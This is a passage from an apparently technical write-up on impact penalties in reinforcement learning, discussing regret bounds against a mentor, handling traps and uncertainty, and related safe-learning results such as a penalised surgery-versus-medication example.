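The agent's impact cannot be negative, so this is at most N plus λ times the mentor's impact. If N is sublinear and the mentor has no impact, the regret is sublinear however large λ is. If the mentor has an impact of 0.001 per step and λ is 10, the agent loses at most 0.01 per step in the long run. But if the mentor follows the mild policy from the earlier example, with an impact of 0.1, the bound for the same λ rises to 1 per step, and the agent would idle and lose 0.9.

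Proving that N is sublinear in a world with traps would require at least three things that the convergence theorem for AUP lacks.

The agent needs a mentor or a safe fallback while it learns, since AUP learns its penalty by trying every action. The no-op action has zero penalty but is not necessarily a safe fallback, because doing nothing is dangerous in a moving car, for example.

In unfamiliar states, the agent could assume the largest impact that its data allow, C + u, where C is its estimate of the impact and u is its remaining uncertainty, and ask for help when u is large. With a penalty weight of λ, the total penalty would be λC + λu. More evidence would shrink λu, just as it makes a pessimistic agent less cautious, while λC would continue to discourage familiar harms. To estimate u in new states, the agent would also need some form of local generalization, meaning that similar states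 have similar impacts. This assumption may fail for AUP, because a crate one square from a corner and a crate in the corner look alike but leave very different options.

The bound above compares the agent with a mentor, so it would be useful if the mentor had low impact. The best penalised policy is a harder standard to meet, and the agent usually cannot match the optimal policy for the original reward.

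Recent results provide some of these elements. Plaut and colleagues use a mentor, a rule for unfamiliar states and a comparison policy. Their agent ignores rewards, so their argument should still hold when an impact penalty is subtracted from the reward. But the agent would ignore the penalty too, and would cause about as much impact as its mentor. Turner and colleagues expect AUP to be compatible with safe learning methods, but do not combine the two.

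Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, keep an agent inside a safe region with high probability while it learns. Its regret against a specified class of simple controllers grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. When the safety limit affects the best controller, the agent learns faster than it would without the limit. However, these results are for a safety limit rather than a penalty, and only for a one-dimensional system.

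*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* comes closer in form, with a fixed penalty β on the rate of harm relative to a reference action. In its example, four patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives a total outcome of 30 but harms patients in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate. Without discounting, the second plan has the higher penalised value when β is above 0.5.

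The paper bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best penalised policy. The bound combines the error in estimating harm, the error in learning the policy from the adjusted outcomes, and an effect of the starting estimate. The agent learns from records of past decisions, so it takes no risks while learning, but it has no mentor to ask about cases the records do not cover. The penalty also depends on how closely a patient's result after surgery would match the same patient's result after medication. No patient receives both at the same step, so the designer cannot estimate this even from unlimited records and has to assume a value.
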